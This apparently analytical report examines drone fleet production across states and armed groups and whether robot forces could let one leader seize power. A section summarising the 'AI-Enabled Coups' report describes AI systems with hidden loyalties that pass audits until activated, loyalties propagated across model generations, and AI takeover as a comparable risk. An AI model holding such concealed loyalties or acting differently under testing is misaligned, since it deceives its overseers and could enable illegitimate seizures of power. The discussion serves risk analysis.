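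### Could AI supply the organisation?

AI could plausibly take over much of a fleet's office work, such as planning routes, ordering parts, scheduling repairs and training new pilots. A small group might then run a force that now needs a large staff. Kempkey and colleagues consider whether AI could also shorten the decades of training and funding that foreign sponsors need to build up allied armed groups. They call this plausible but have little confidence in it, because AI has not yet enabled groups to coordinate in ways they couldn't before.

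In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds where there is plenty of data, many chances to practise, and stable institutions that settle what counts as a good result. War usually has none of these. Automation also tends to create new work around the task it replaces. Cars, for example, replaced horse-drawn carriages but required roads, garages and petrol stations. By this argument, a drone fleet with fewer pilots may need more programmers, data analysts and radio specialists.

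Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the American "Star Wars" missile defence project. Parnas argued that nobody could trust the software, because it had to work the first time, against weapons whose characteristics the enemy might change on the day of the attack. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and technicians in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of their trucks. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

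The war in Ukraine is very different from Parnas's missile war. It has lasted more than four years, it produces video of attacks every day, and developers can send out a fix within days. So data on FPV strikes isn't scarce, at least for Ukraine and Russia. Lindsay was writing when ChatGPT was new, and AI can now do much more of the programming and planning. These advances weaken the objection that military software is too complex for people to manage. They do less to answer the objection about data, because an army starting a new war, in different terrain and against a different enemy, would again have few relevant examples to learn from.

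Lindsay expects armies to use AI mostly in settings with established rules and records. A government that patrols its own cities has detailed maps, camera footage and years to test its software. Automation is therefore likely to be easier there than at the front.

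## Who has fielded large fleets so far, and has military power spread?

Only Ukraine and Russia have used small drones by the million. Iran has launched long-range drones by the thousand, and China has the factories for a very large fleet but has not used one in war. Armed groups have sometimes gained a lot from drones, but even the busiest seems to have used them at only about 2% of Ukraine's current rate. Military power has spread mainly to middle-sized states that can organise an industry, and much less to groups that can't.

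Most of the figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine wants donors to pay for more production, and its intelligence agencies supply most figures on Russia. Officials and reporters also mix up what factories could make, what they plan to make and what they have made.

### Ukraine

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The defence ministry planned to make 7 million in 2026.

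Later figures for Ukrainian drone production in 2026 seem to conflict. In July, *Pentagon Admits US Drone Production Remains Far Behind Ukraine* (Zakharchenko, 2026) put the expected total at 6 to 7 million FPV drones. That same month, Zelensky claimed 10 million drones a year. In November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated 8 to 9 million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026).

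Firsov counted only FPV drones, not bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors, whereas Zelensky seems to have counted every type. The two figures agree if Ukraine makes 1 to 2 million drones of other types. Zelensky was also describing a yearly rate, which may be higher than the total for a year in which production was still growing. Pryamy's *Ukraine already produces 10 million drones per year* paraphrases the claim as one about capacity, though Zelensky's quoted words are about current production. The July forecast may also have been too low. A total of 8 to 10 million drones of all types in 2026 seems most likely, but this range is based on a politician's claim and a soldier's estimate.

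Capacity has been a poor guide to output. In June 2025, Zelensky said Ukraine could make about eight million uncrewed systems a year but lacked the money, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*. Ukraine made roughly half that many in 2025. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, which the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine published in January 2026, put capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million, across more than 160 companies.

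The headline of Powers's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is also misleading. The ministry had announced that deliveries were almost 3.7 times the previous year's level, an increase of almost 270%. The figure also covers deliveries rather than production and, according to RBC-Ukraine's report of the announcement, only FPV drones bought through the ministry's procurement agency. Deliveries through one agency can grow much faster than national output if the agency takes over purchases that military units and charities used to make.

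Ukraine also seems to make far more drones than it flies. Its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said its uncrewed units carried out nearly 357,000 combat missions in April 2026 (quoted in Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). At that rate, they would carry out about 4.3 million missions a year, half the number of FPV drones in Firsov's estimate, and some of the missions used drones that return. Training, stockpiles and faulty drones probably explain much of the gap, but some of it may be exaggeration.

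Long-range drones are a small share of the total. Zelensky put the average at 300 a day in August 2026, or about 110,000 a year, and set a goal of 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The defence ministry had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots by July, almost double the number for all of 2025, according to Bodnar's *Ministry of Defence has procured more than 22,000 ground-based drones* (2026).

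### Russia

Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Syrskyi. In April, Ukraine's General Staff had put the plan at more than 7 million, 3 million above the previous year's figure, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies about 4 million in 2025, but Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025* had reported a plan for 2 million. Either Russia made twice as many drones as it planned, or one of the Ukrainian estimates was badly wrong.

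Russian sources support the trend, though not the totals. Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production* reports, citing Russian official statistics, that output of drones and related aircraft was 117% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier. In July a deputy defence minister said that drone deliveries to the army had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to Russian state media (Sputnik, *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026).

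Estimates of Russia's long-range drone production also differ widely. Syrskyi said in January 2026 that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and wanted to reach 1,000 (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production*, 2026). The trade publication Defense Express, using data from Ukrainian military intelligence, put output that month at about 142 a day, including decoys. Russia launched 5,131 such drones in December 2025, or about 166 a day, which fits the lower figure much better unless Russia was stockpiling most of its output.

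Defense Express expected Russian drone production to rise to about 455 a day by December 2026 (Litnarovych, *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*). The plan for the year was 110,000 drones, made up of about 60,000 strike drones and 50,000 decoys. In October, Ukrainian intelligence still put the year's order at more than 100,000 (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*).

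If these figures are roughly right, a country with less than a third of Russia's population is making at least as many FPV drones and a similar number of long-range ones.

### China, the United States and Iran

China probably has the greatest capacity to build a fleet, but little is public about how many military drones it has. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* quotes a representative of the state-linked company Poly Technologies as saying the government had ordered almost a million. In December 2026 a Chinese aircraft maker showed two jet-powered attack drones and said it would start by building 10,000 a year, on production lines that could eventually make 100,000. Newdick (2026), in *China's Shahed-Like Drones Point To A Potentially Alarming New Scale*, found no sign that China had ordered anything close to that number.

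RUSI's guest commentary *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* cites a much larger estimate, that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year. A billion drones with 40 grams of magnets each would need 40,000 tonnes of magnets, only about 13% of what China made in 2024. Finding enough crews would be harder. If each crew of three used 1,000 drones a year, China would need three million people to fly them, more than it has in its active armed forces.

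Automation could reduce that number greatly. Engineers at China Electronics Technology Group, a large state-owned company, said on state television that one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). They also said the drones could complete a mission together without any signal. However, a demonstration is much easier than a battle against jammers and air defences.

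The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press cites. The Army secretary wants at least a million one-way attack drones within two to three years, and the government has proposed $54.6 billion for its main autonomous warfare office in the 2027 budget, according to Quwa's *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China*. The Pentagon's own drone-buying programme planned to order fewer than 200,000 by February 2027, so meeting the Army secretary's target would require a large increase in orders.

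Iran had fewer drones but used them very quickly. Before the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, it made 200 to 500 Shaheds a month and had between several thousand and more than 10,000 in stock, according to BISI's *The Shahed model*. Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the ceasefire on 7 April, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Replacing them at the pre-war rate would take between nine months and almost two years, even if Iran's factories had not been damaged.

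The campaign was also hard to sustain. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Russia often launches 700 missiles and drones in a day, but Iran reached that level for perhaps only the first two or three days of the war. By early April, Iran and its allies were launching only about 20 to 50 drones a day, although they launched about 137 on the day of the ceasefire.

| Country | Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
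|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2023 | 800,000 | Drones made | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine | 2024 | 2.2 million | Drones made | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine | 2025 | At least 4 million | Drones made | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukraine | 2026 | 8 to 9 million | FPV drones made, one soldier's estimate | RBC-Ukraine |
| Ukraine | July 2026 | 10 million a year | All drones, president's claim | Pryamy |
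| Russia | 2025 | About 4 million | FPV drones, implied by a Ukrainian estimate | RBC-Ukraine |
| Russia | 2026 | 7.3 million | FPV drones planned, Ukrainian estimate | Romanenko |
| Russia | 2026 | 110,000 | Long-range drones and decoys planned, Ukrainian estimate | Litnarovych |
| China | Undated order | Almost 1 million | Drones ordered, company's claim | Defence Blog |
| United States | Yearly rate | About 100,000 | Combat drones made | Euromaidan Press |
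| Iran and allied militias | Up to 7 April 2026 | About 4,400 | One-way attack drones launched | Washington Institute |

Smaller states are far behind, even rich ones such as Taiwan, which planned 10,000 military drones for 2025. But the Myanmar military's purchases of agricultural drones suggest that a government with little industry of its own can get a useful fleet if a large producer will sell to it.

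### Armed groups

Armed groups build their drones, buy them or receive them from a state. Most combine these methods but usually rely on one for the bulk of their drones.

| Group | Large recorded use | Main source of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | About 70 drones over Mosul within 24 hours, around early 2017 | Bought, then modified |
| Houthis | 851 armed drones launched at Saudi Arabia, 2015 to 2021 | Supplied by Iran, with some local assembly |
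| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | Up to 20 strikes a day, late 2024 | Home-built, with some supplied by Ukraine |
| Myanmar's resistance | More than 20,000 bombs in an offensive that began in late 2023 | Bought, with some home-built |
| Mexican cartels | 260 attacks in the first half of 2023 | Bought, then modified |

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria, was the first to use small armed drones regularly, fitting commercial quadcopters with grenade-sized bombs. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, said in 2017 that the Iraqi advance on Mosul had nearly stopped on the day 70 drones were in the air. The group's attacks declined as it lost its workshops and supply routes and as its opponents brought in jammers.

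The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have had more advanced drones because Iran provides designs and important parts. The Saudi-led coalition said in December 2021 that the Houthis had launched 851 armed drones at Saudi Arabia since 2015, fewer than three a week on average. They later also used drones against ships in the Red Sea. Their drones can fly hundreds of kilometres, unlike the other groups' small quadcopters, but the supply depends on Iran and on smugglers getting past naval patrols.

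Mexican cartels carried out only five drone attacks in 2020, but 107 the next year and 233 the year after that, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. The first six months of 2023 alone brought 260, or about 1.4 a day. Later figures mostly don't count attacks. Steven Willoughby, a counter-drone official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told senators in 2025 that the department had detected more than 27,000 drones near the Mexican border in the second half of 2024. Many drones near the border carry drugs or watch patrols, so that total is a poor measure of attacks.

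Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that cartel attacks were already growing before those reports. Cartels may have little use for thousands of drones a day, because they mostly fight rivals and police and don't need to hold a front line.

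Myanmar's resistance seems to have dropped bombs from drones at the highest rate that any armed group has sustained for weeks. If the rebels dropped their 20,000 bombs between the start of the offensive in late October 2023 and a ceasefire the following January, they dropped about 260 a day. If the count runs to August 2024, when they captured the city of Lashio, the rate was about 70 a day. The higher rate is about 2% of the almost 12,000 drone missions a day that Ukraine flew in April 2026. The rebels needed fewer drones than bombs, because an agricultural drone can return and drop more. If each drone dropped five bombs a day, the higher rate required about 50 drones flying each day, plus spares.

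Chinese pressure and the army's jammers stopped the rebels from going further. China helped arrange the ceasefire and later restricted drone exports. The rebels had plenty of motivation and several years of practice, but no other country nearby could sell them large numbers of drones.

### Orwell's argument about cheap weapons

George Orwell argued in "You and the Atom Bomb" (1945) that the cost of the dominant weapon affects who holds political power. Cheap and simple weapons, such as muskets and rifles, give ordinary people a chance against their rulers. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour strong states, because few others can make them. Orwell feared that atomic bombs would leave the world to two or three superstates that nobody could overthrow.

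Small drones seem to support the hopeful view that military power can spread. They cost about as much as a phone, and rebels in Syria and Myanmar used them to help defeat regular soldiers. The Syrian rebels overthrew the government, but drones were only one reason, since Assad's army was also demoralised and its allies were busy elsewhere.

The record since then is less encouraging for armed groups. Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Jammers are one answer, and a state can usually afford more of them. A state like Russia can also form more counter-drone units than any armed group could. Syrskyi reported in May 2026 that Russia was hurriedly forming four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries to counter Ukrainian attack drones.

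Orwell's rifle also needed a person to carry it. An army with a million rifles needed about a million people willing to fight, so the weapon favoured whoever had popular support. A force with a million drones may need only a few thousand people. Cheap drones could therefore help a rich ruler with few supporters more than a popular movement with little money, even though the movement can afford some too.

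Although individual drones are cheap enough to fit Orwell's description of a democratic weapon, a fleet of millions depends on a few industrial states, as tanks and bombers did. A cheap weapon can still be hard to make in quantity. A village smith could repair a musket, but no village can make a thermal sensor or refine neodymium.

### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military adoption appeared in the previous section, argues that the world has entered an age of "precise mass". *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, which he wrote with Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, defines this as the use of large numbers of cheap, increasingly autonomous weapons with accurate guidance. For most of the past few decades, armies had to choose between a few accurate missiles and many inaccurate shells. Horowitz and Kahn think that great powers, minor powers and non-state groups will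 all be able to field accurate weapons in large numbers.

The argument holds up well for states. Horowitz and Kahn note that Russia, Ukraine and Iran have all produced tens of thousands to millions of drones a year, while Lockheed Martin hopes to raise production of its most advanced anti-ship missile to about 500 a year. Iran kept launching drones for more than five weeks under heavy bombing. The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone and first used its version against Iran.

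Iran's campaign also had large economic effects, although defenders shot down about 90% of the drones. The Washington Institute reports that Iranian drones and missiles together cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17% and paralysed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. A fleet's power evidently depends on what it can reach as well as on its size. Russia launched more than twice as many drones over nearly the same period, and defenders shot down a similar share, but its campaign disrupted the world economy less. Iran's targets were only 100 to 300 km from its launch sites, and many mattered to global energy supplies.

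The other part of the case is that drones cost far less than the missiles that shoot them down. Horowitz and Kahn put the price of a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million and the drone it shoots down at $35,000. At that price, Iran's 4,400 drones cost roughly $154 million, as much as about 40 Patriots. Zelensky said the Middle East used more Patriot missiles in three days than Ukraine had used since 2022.

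Besides Patriots, defenders can use interceptor drones. Powers describes Ukrainian models that cost less than $2,000 each, so a defender could use ten against each $35,000 Shahed and still spend less than the attacker. According to BISI, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed ten-year defence agreements with Ukraine during the war partly to obtain such systems. If the interceptors work as well in the Gulf as in Ukraine, attackers will need more or faster drones to get the same results. Interceptors are probably one reason Russia is moving to jet-powered drones.

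Many armed groups can now hit a particular vehicle or building, which few could do before. None has yet done so at the scale of even a fairly small state at war, and the groups that came closest depended on a foreign supplier. Their fleets may keep growing, but Horowitz's own theory gives a reason to doubt it, since cheap drones lower the cost of a fleet without giving a group the organisation to run it.

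### Have drones revolutionised war?

In "Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed support from other forces. They rejected the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, reduce the gap between weak and strong armies, and make close combat unnecessary. In their view, air war remains a contest between hiding and finding, which armies with more skill and better equipment usually win.

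At the front, the war in Ukraine supports their first conclusion. Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war to two, three or four, according to Firsov, because reconnaissance drones see nearly everyone who moves and FPV drones can catch them. This makes attacking very hard. Farther from the front, the attacker has done better. Militarnyi cites a Reuters report that Russian petrol production had fallen to about 80,000 tonnes a day by the end of August 2026, when the country needed about 115,000. Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries were a major cause.

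Drones have also narrowed the gap between Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine probably could not have held the front for so long without them, given its shortage of soldiers and shells. But Russia has since copied many of Ukraine's methods, as Syrskyi acknowledges, and now plans to build nearly as many FPV drones as Ukraine. Such an advantage helps the weaker side, but it doesn't remove the difference in strength if the stronger side can copy it within a few years.

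Close combat has become rarer but has not disappeared. Firsov says Russia can take territory only with infantry assaults. So far, Ukraine's ground robots have replaced people more on dangerous journeys than in fighting.

Calcara and co-authors were right that drone warfare is still a contest between hiding and finding, but they underestimated how much cheap drones would change it. The wars they studied mostly featured larger drones that cost millions of dollars, so losing a few mattered. Ukraine can lose thousands of small drones a day and replace them. Air defences and jammers still stop most drones, yet drones now carry out the great majority of strikes on the battlefield. Whether that counts as a revolution depends on the definition. Drones have changed how soldiers move, hide and die, but they have not given either side a decisive victory in more than four years of war.

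### Can small rich states match populous ones?

Layton's *Our New Model Robot Armies* suggested that if machines can replace soldiers, small wealthy countries might produce more fighting power than much larger poor ones. It cited a 2018 forecast by the Australian general Mick Ryan that by 2030 a battlegroup of about 1,200 soldiers could need only 250 or 300, alongside several thousand robots. Layton also warned that such an army would need many skilled technicians, so it would save fewer people than the battlegroup's smaller size suggests.

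Ukraine is the best evidence that a smaller population can keep up with a larger one in drones. But it is one of the poorest countries in Europe, so its example doesn't show that wealth is enough. Foreign money, including a €1.2 billion payment from the European Union in October 2026 for drones and missiles, pays for much of its war effort. Zelensky has repeatedly said that Ukrainian factories could make more with more funding, most recently in the Kyiv Independent's *'We need more money'*. A rich country with Ukraine's factories and experience could presumably build a larger fleet.

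When Iran attacked the Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones in the first eight days of March, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Its defences stopped most of them, but the Gulf states quickly began to run short of interceptors and looked to the United States, which also needed its own. These rich states had bought excellent defences in small numbers, and no amount of money could produce thousands more missiles within weeks.

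A rich country with a few million inhabitants could afford a large fleet if it prepared in advance. On the assumptions in the previous section, a force that used a million basic drones a year would cost about $690 million and need 6,000 people, which is well within such a country's reach. It would still need a foreign supplier for most of the parts, probably China. It would also have to protect its factories, ports and power stations, which would all be in a small area that a neighbour's drones could reach within an hour or two.

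## Could one leader use a robot force to seize or keep power?

No leader could seize or keep power today with machines alone, because a large fleet still needs thousands of people to fly, load and repair it. A smaller robot force might be enough to take a capital if the army didn't intervene. Holding a country for years would take machines that can also make arrests, guard buildings and maintain one another.

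The argument that this will become possible has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power by force needs soldiers and police to carry out the orders.
2. Soldiers and police can refuse, change sides or leak the plan.
3. Machines that simply obey can do the same work.
4. A person who commands enough of these machines may need nobody else's agreement.

### When troops refuse

In March 1917, Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison of Petrograd, then Russia's capital, to put down strikes and bread protests. Troops shot dozens of demonstrators. The next morning, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment, who had done some of the shooting, mutinied, and other regiments joined them within hours. The tsar abdicated three days later.

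In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed the KGB's Alpha commandos to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin led the resistance with a large crowd outside. Alpha's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, predicts that automation will weaken two checks that security forces place on a government. The forces can refuse particular orders, as Alpha did. They can also overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or let others overthrow it.

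Refusal often fails, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. China's leaders replaced him and found enough willing troops, who killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

Disobedient soldiers can also do harm by staging coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Many of the plotters were officers, like those who overthrew Chile's elected president in 1973. An obedient robot force could prevent its generals from overthrowing an elected government, but it could also make it easier for that government to use force against citizens.

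### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any military and follow every citizen around.

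Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are strong in AI. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave the figure of 10 million drones in an interview on 27 February 2026 (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Asked what could go wrong with autonomous weapons, he described "an army of 10 million drones" coordinated by one person or a small group, and called for a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". The number was a hypothetical example, not a forecast. Headlines such as Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) omitted the small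 group. Ukraine now makes about that many drones a year, but on the earlier assumptions, using them would take about 60,000 people.

Amodei was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had just ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently, and said democracies might need them if their adversaries had them.

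The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Pirate Wires that the department already had all kinds of restrictions and safety tests, and that nobody could predict every exception that three million people might need. This is a reasonable answer to worries about accidents but a weaker one to worries about a coup, because a leader planning a coup would be willing to break or rewrite the rules.

Amodei also told CBS News that today's AI was "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Six months later, Ukrainian commanders said that Russia was using fully autonomous drones against civilians (Tangermann, 2026, *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians*). If they are right, poor reliability does not stop an army that is willing to hit the wrong people, and it might not deter a ruler who wanted to terrify a city.

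### Three ways to gain control of the machines

The Forethought report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that robots can fully replace soldiers. It describes three risk factors: machines loyal to an office-holder, machines with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

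Robots could become loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The president, who is legally the commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders, and everyone wants them delivered quickly. The developers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the president ends up with a force that will carry out some illegal orders.

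A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group against those it officially answers to. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. It thinks the head of a leading AI company is most likely to be responsible, though an official or a foreign government could be too. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, the company head could tell one generation of systems to hide the same loyalty in the next. The loyalty could eventually spread to the software in military robots. Testing the robots before buying them might not reveal it, because a disloyal system could behave well until it was ordered to act.

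Some of this is already possible on a small scale. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Black-box audits, which examine only a model's behavior, can miss these loyalties. The paper also mentions a widely used model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

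These examples fall far short of a fleet that waits years for a secret order, and there is no public evidence that any weapon has such a loyalty. Auditors who can inspect a model's internals and training data should be more likely to find one. Forethought accepts that detection may improve as fast as concealment, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far more capable than everyone else's. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress sped up enough, a lead of a few months could be a very large advantage. A president with such a system could use it to find legal loopholes and weaknesses in military networks, or to predict which machines would obey an illegal order. *The coup that arrived early*, a critical response to the report, argues that part of the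 report's framing is already out of date, and that institutions meant to prevent these dangers may be reproducing them.

In a summary of their report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call the risk of such a coup comparable in importance to the risk of an AI takeover. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group.

### Four military routes to a coup

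| Route | What the plotter does | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Orders machines that put one person's commands first | A robot force in the military |
| Secret loyalty | Activates a loyalty that the buyers never found | A robot force built with compromised AI |
| Hacking | Takes over some machines and disables others | A robot force with shared weaknesses |
| Secret build-up | Builds a new force out of sight | AI and factories that need very few workers |

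A sitting leader could most easily seize or keep power by exploiting a flawed command structure, since this requires no hidden code or secret factory. Hacking an entire military at once seems far-fetched, but would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the machines and reused the same software.

Secretly building millions of drones looks hardest because it would take so many parts. A few thousand would be much easier to hide. Ukraine smuggled 117 armed drones deep into Russia in 2025. A head of state could also order a "personal guard" of robots through a procurement office with little oversight.

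### How large a force would it take?

Some coups have needed very few people. Forethought gives three examples from research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1964, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene, out of fear of bloodshed, confusion, or a belief that the plotters had already won. In Gabon, though, French paratroopers restored the president within two days.

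A few thousand drones could probably trap a government in its offices and keep crowds off the streets for a few days. The army and the civil service would then have to decide whether to accept the new ruler. AI could influence that decision as well. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell them that the coup has broad support.

Holding a country takes a far larger force than seizing power. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents. That is 60,000 for a capital of three million people, or a million for a country of 50 million. The rule is for places with an armed rebellion, so a ruler who faced only scattered protests could manage with fewer.

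Cost may not be much of an obstacle once humanoid robots can do the work. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Replacing 60,000 guards who each work 2,000 hours a year could therefore cost about $2.2 billion a year at $18 an hour, or $120 million at $1. But no humanoid on sale can yet replace a police officer.

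Amodei's scenario of a drone following every citizen is much less practical. If each battery lasts half an hour and takes three minutes to change, as assumed earlier, a country of 50 million would need 25 million people just to change batteries. But a ruler could use phone records and cameras to identify the few thousand people who organise protests, and have drones follow only them.

### Work that still needs people

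Drones are more useful for destroying things than for governing. They can close a road, enforce a curfew and kill people who ignore it, but they can't search a flat, question a suspect or guard a prisoner. Even in Ukraine, Russia still needs infantry to take ground. Ground robots could do some of this work, and people's fear of the machines could make even more of it unnecessary. Russian soldiers, for example, have already surrendered to Ukrainian machines.

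A ruler also needs the country to keep working. Power engineers, dock workers and tax officials can all go on strike, and killing them would not get their work done. Forethought responds that AI and robots could replace the strikers. That would require automating much of the economy as well as the army, which is a far larger task than automating the army alone.

The people who run the fleet could refuse too. The 10,000 patrol drones in the earlier example needed 5,000 people just to change batteries. If those workers all walked out, the drones would be on the ground within about half an hour. But a depot worker may never see what the drones do, and the ruler could train a replacement much faster than a new pilot. One-way drones need no servicing after launch. Ground crews would therefore be a weak check on a three-day coup and a stronger one on a years-long dictatorship, at least until machines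 do the maintenance.

Communications are another weak point. Otenli (2026), in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems*, points out that autonomous forces rely on communications, positioning and software, which an enemy will try to cut off. During a coup, engineers at a phone company or a foreign software supplier might cut these off. The plotter could use drones that need no communications link, but could not easily redirect or recall them, which would be a serious problem in a city where the plotter's supporters were also on the streets.

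### Rival forces

Most countries have several armed services, and each could have its own machines under a separate commander. De Bruin's research suggests that rival forces make a coup more likely to fail. It also finds that creating a new rival force can provoke the army into attempting a coup, and that fighting between the forces can grow into civil war. A president who sets up a robot guard to prevent a coup might therefore provoke one.

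A professional army might also stay loyal to the constitution and keep control of its own robots. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their colleagues to be loyal too. That expectation could survive partial automation, because if half of an army's strength still depended on people, a plotter would have to worry about what they would do.

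Armies may not stop at partial automation. Forethought expects military competition to push them further, since a country that keeps human soldiers for constitutional reasons may fear losing to one that does not. A coup also would not require every robot to take part. A head of state who could order the army's robots to stay in their depots could remove the main obstacle to a coup by a much smaller force.

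### Would cheap drones help the resistance?

Citizens can buy drones too. In reply to Amodei's warning, DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the same technology would reach criminal groups and other non-state actors, and that Mexican cartels already use drones. Resisters could use them to attack convoys and depots and make it dangerous for a dictator to appear in public.

This probably would not restore the balance. A drone that can kill a general cannot protect a crowd from other drones, and a government can afford far more jammers. Amodei argues in the January essay that drones can counter drones only if both sides have comparably powerful AI. Even if several countries were evenly matched, each government could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI. Good downloadable models would narrow that gap, but the resisters would still need parts and safe places to launch from. In Myanmar,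 where rebels had both for a time, drones helped them win territory in the ongoing civil war.

Armed resistance also gives up one of the main strengths of peaceful protest. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. One reason they give is that soldiers and police are more willing to side with unarmed people. A robot force would not change sides, however peaceful the crowd, so protesters could lose that advantage without gaining anything from cheap drones.

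### An elected leader with a lawful force

An elected leader has legal authority and can buy a fleet of drones openly, for border patrols or for war. Misuse might begin with orders that are arguably lawful. The drones might guard ministries after a riot, then keep an opposition march away from them, and later stop members of parliament from entering the building. Courts can object and parliament can cut off funding, but both usually take weeks, while the drones can act within an hour.

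But leaders who weaken a democracy from within often need little force. Forethought lists Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples of this backsliding. In Hungary and Poland it happened mainly through new laws, friendly judges and control of the media. Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023, and it left office. A robot force would matter most if a leader lost an election and refused to leave. The outcome may then depend on whether armed people keep obeying the leader, and obedient machines would remove that uncertainty.

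There is also a case for obedience. An elected government may need to act quickly against an invasion or a real insurrection, and voters did not choose the engineers or officers who could block its orders. For this reason, Amodei wants democracies to have strong AI-powered defences, with oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

### An autocrat with a robot guard

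Most autocrats already have troops who will fire on protesters, so a robot force might help them more against insiders than against protesters. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to insiders and about a tenth to popular uprisings. An autocrat who replaced the generals with machines would remove the more common threat and would no longer have to share money and offices with the generals to keep them loyal.

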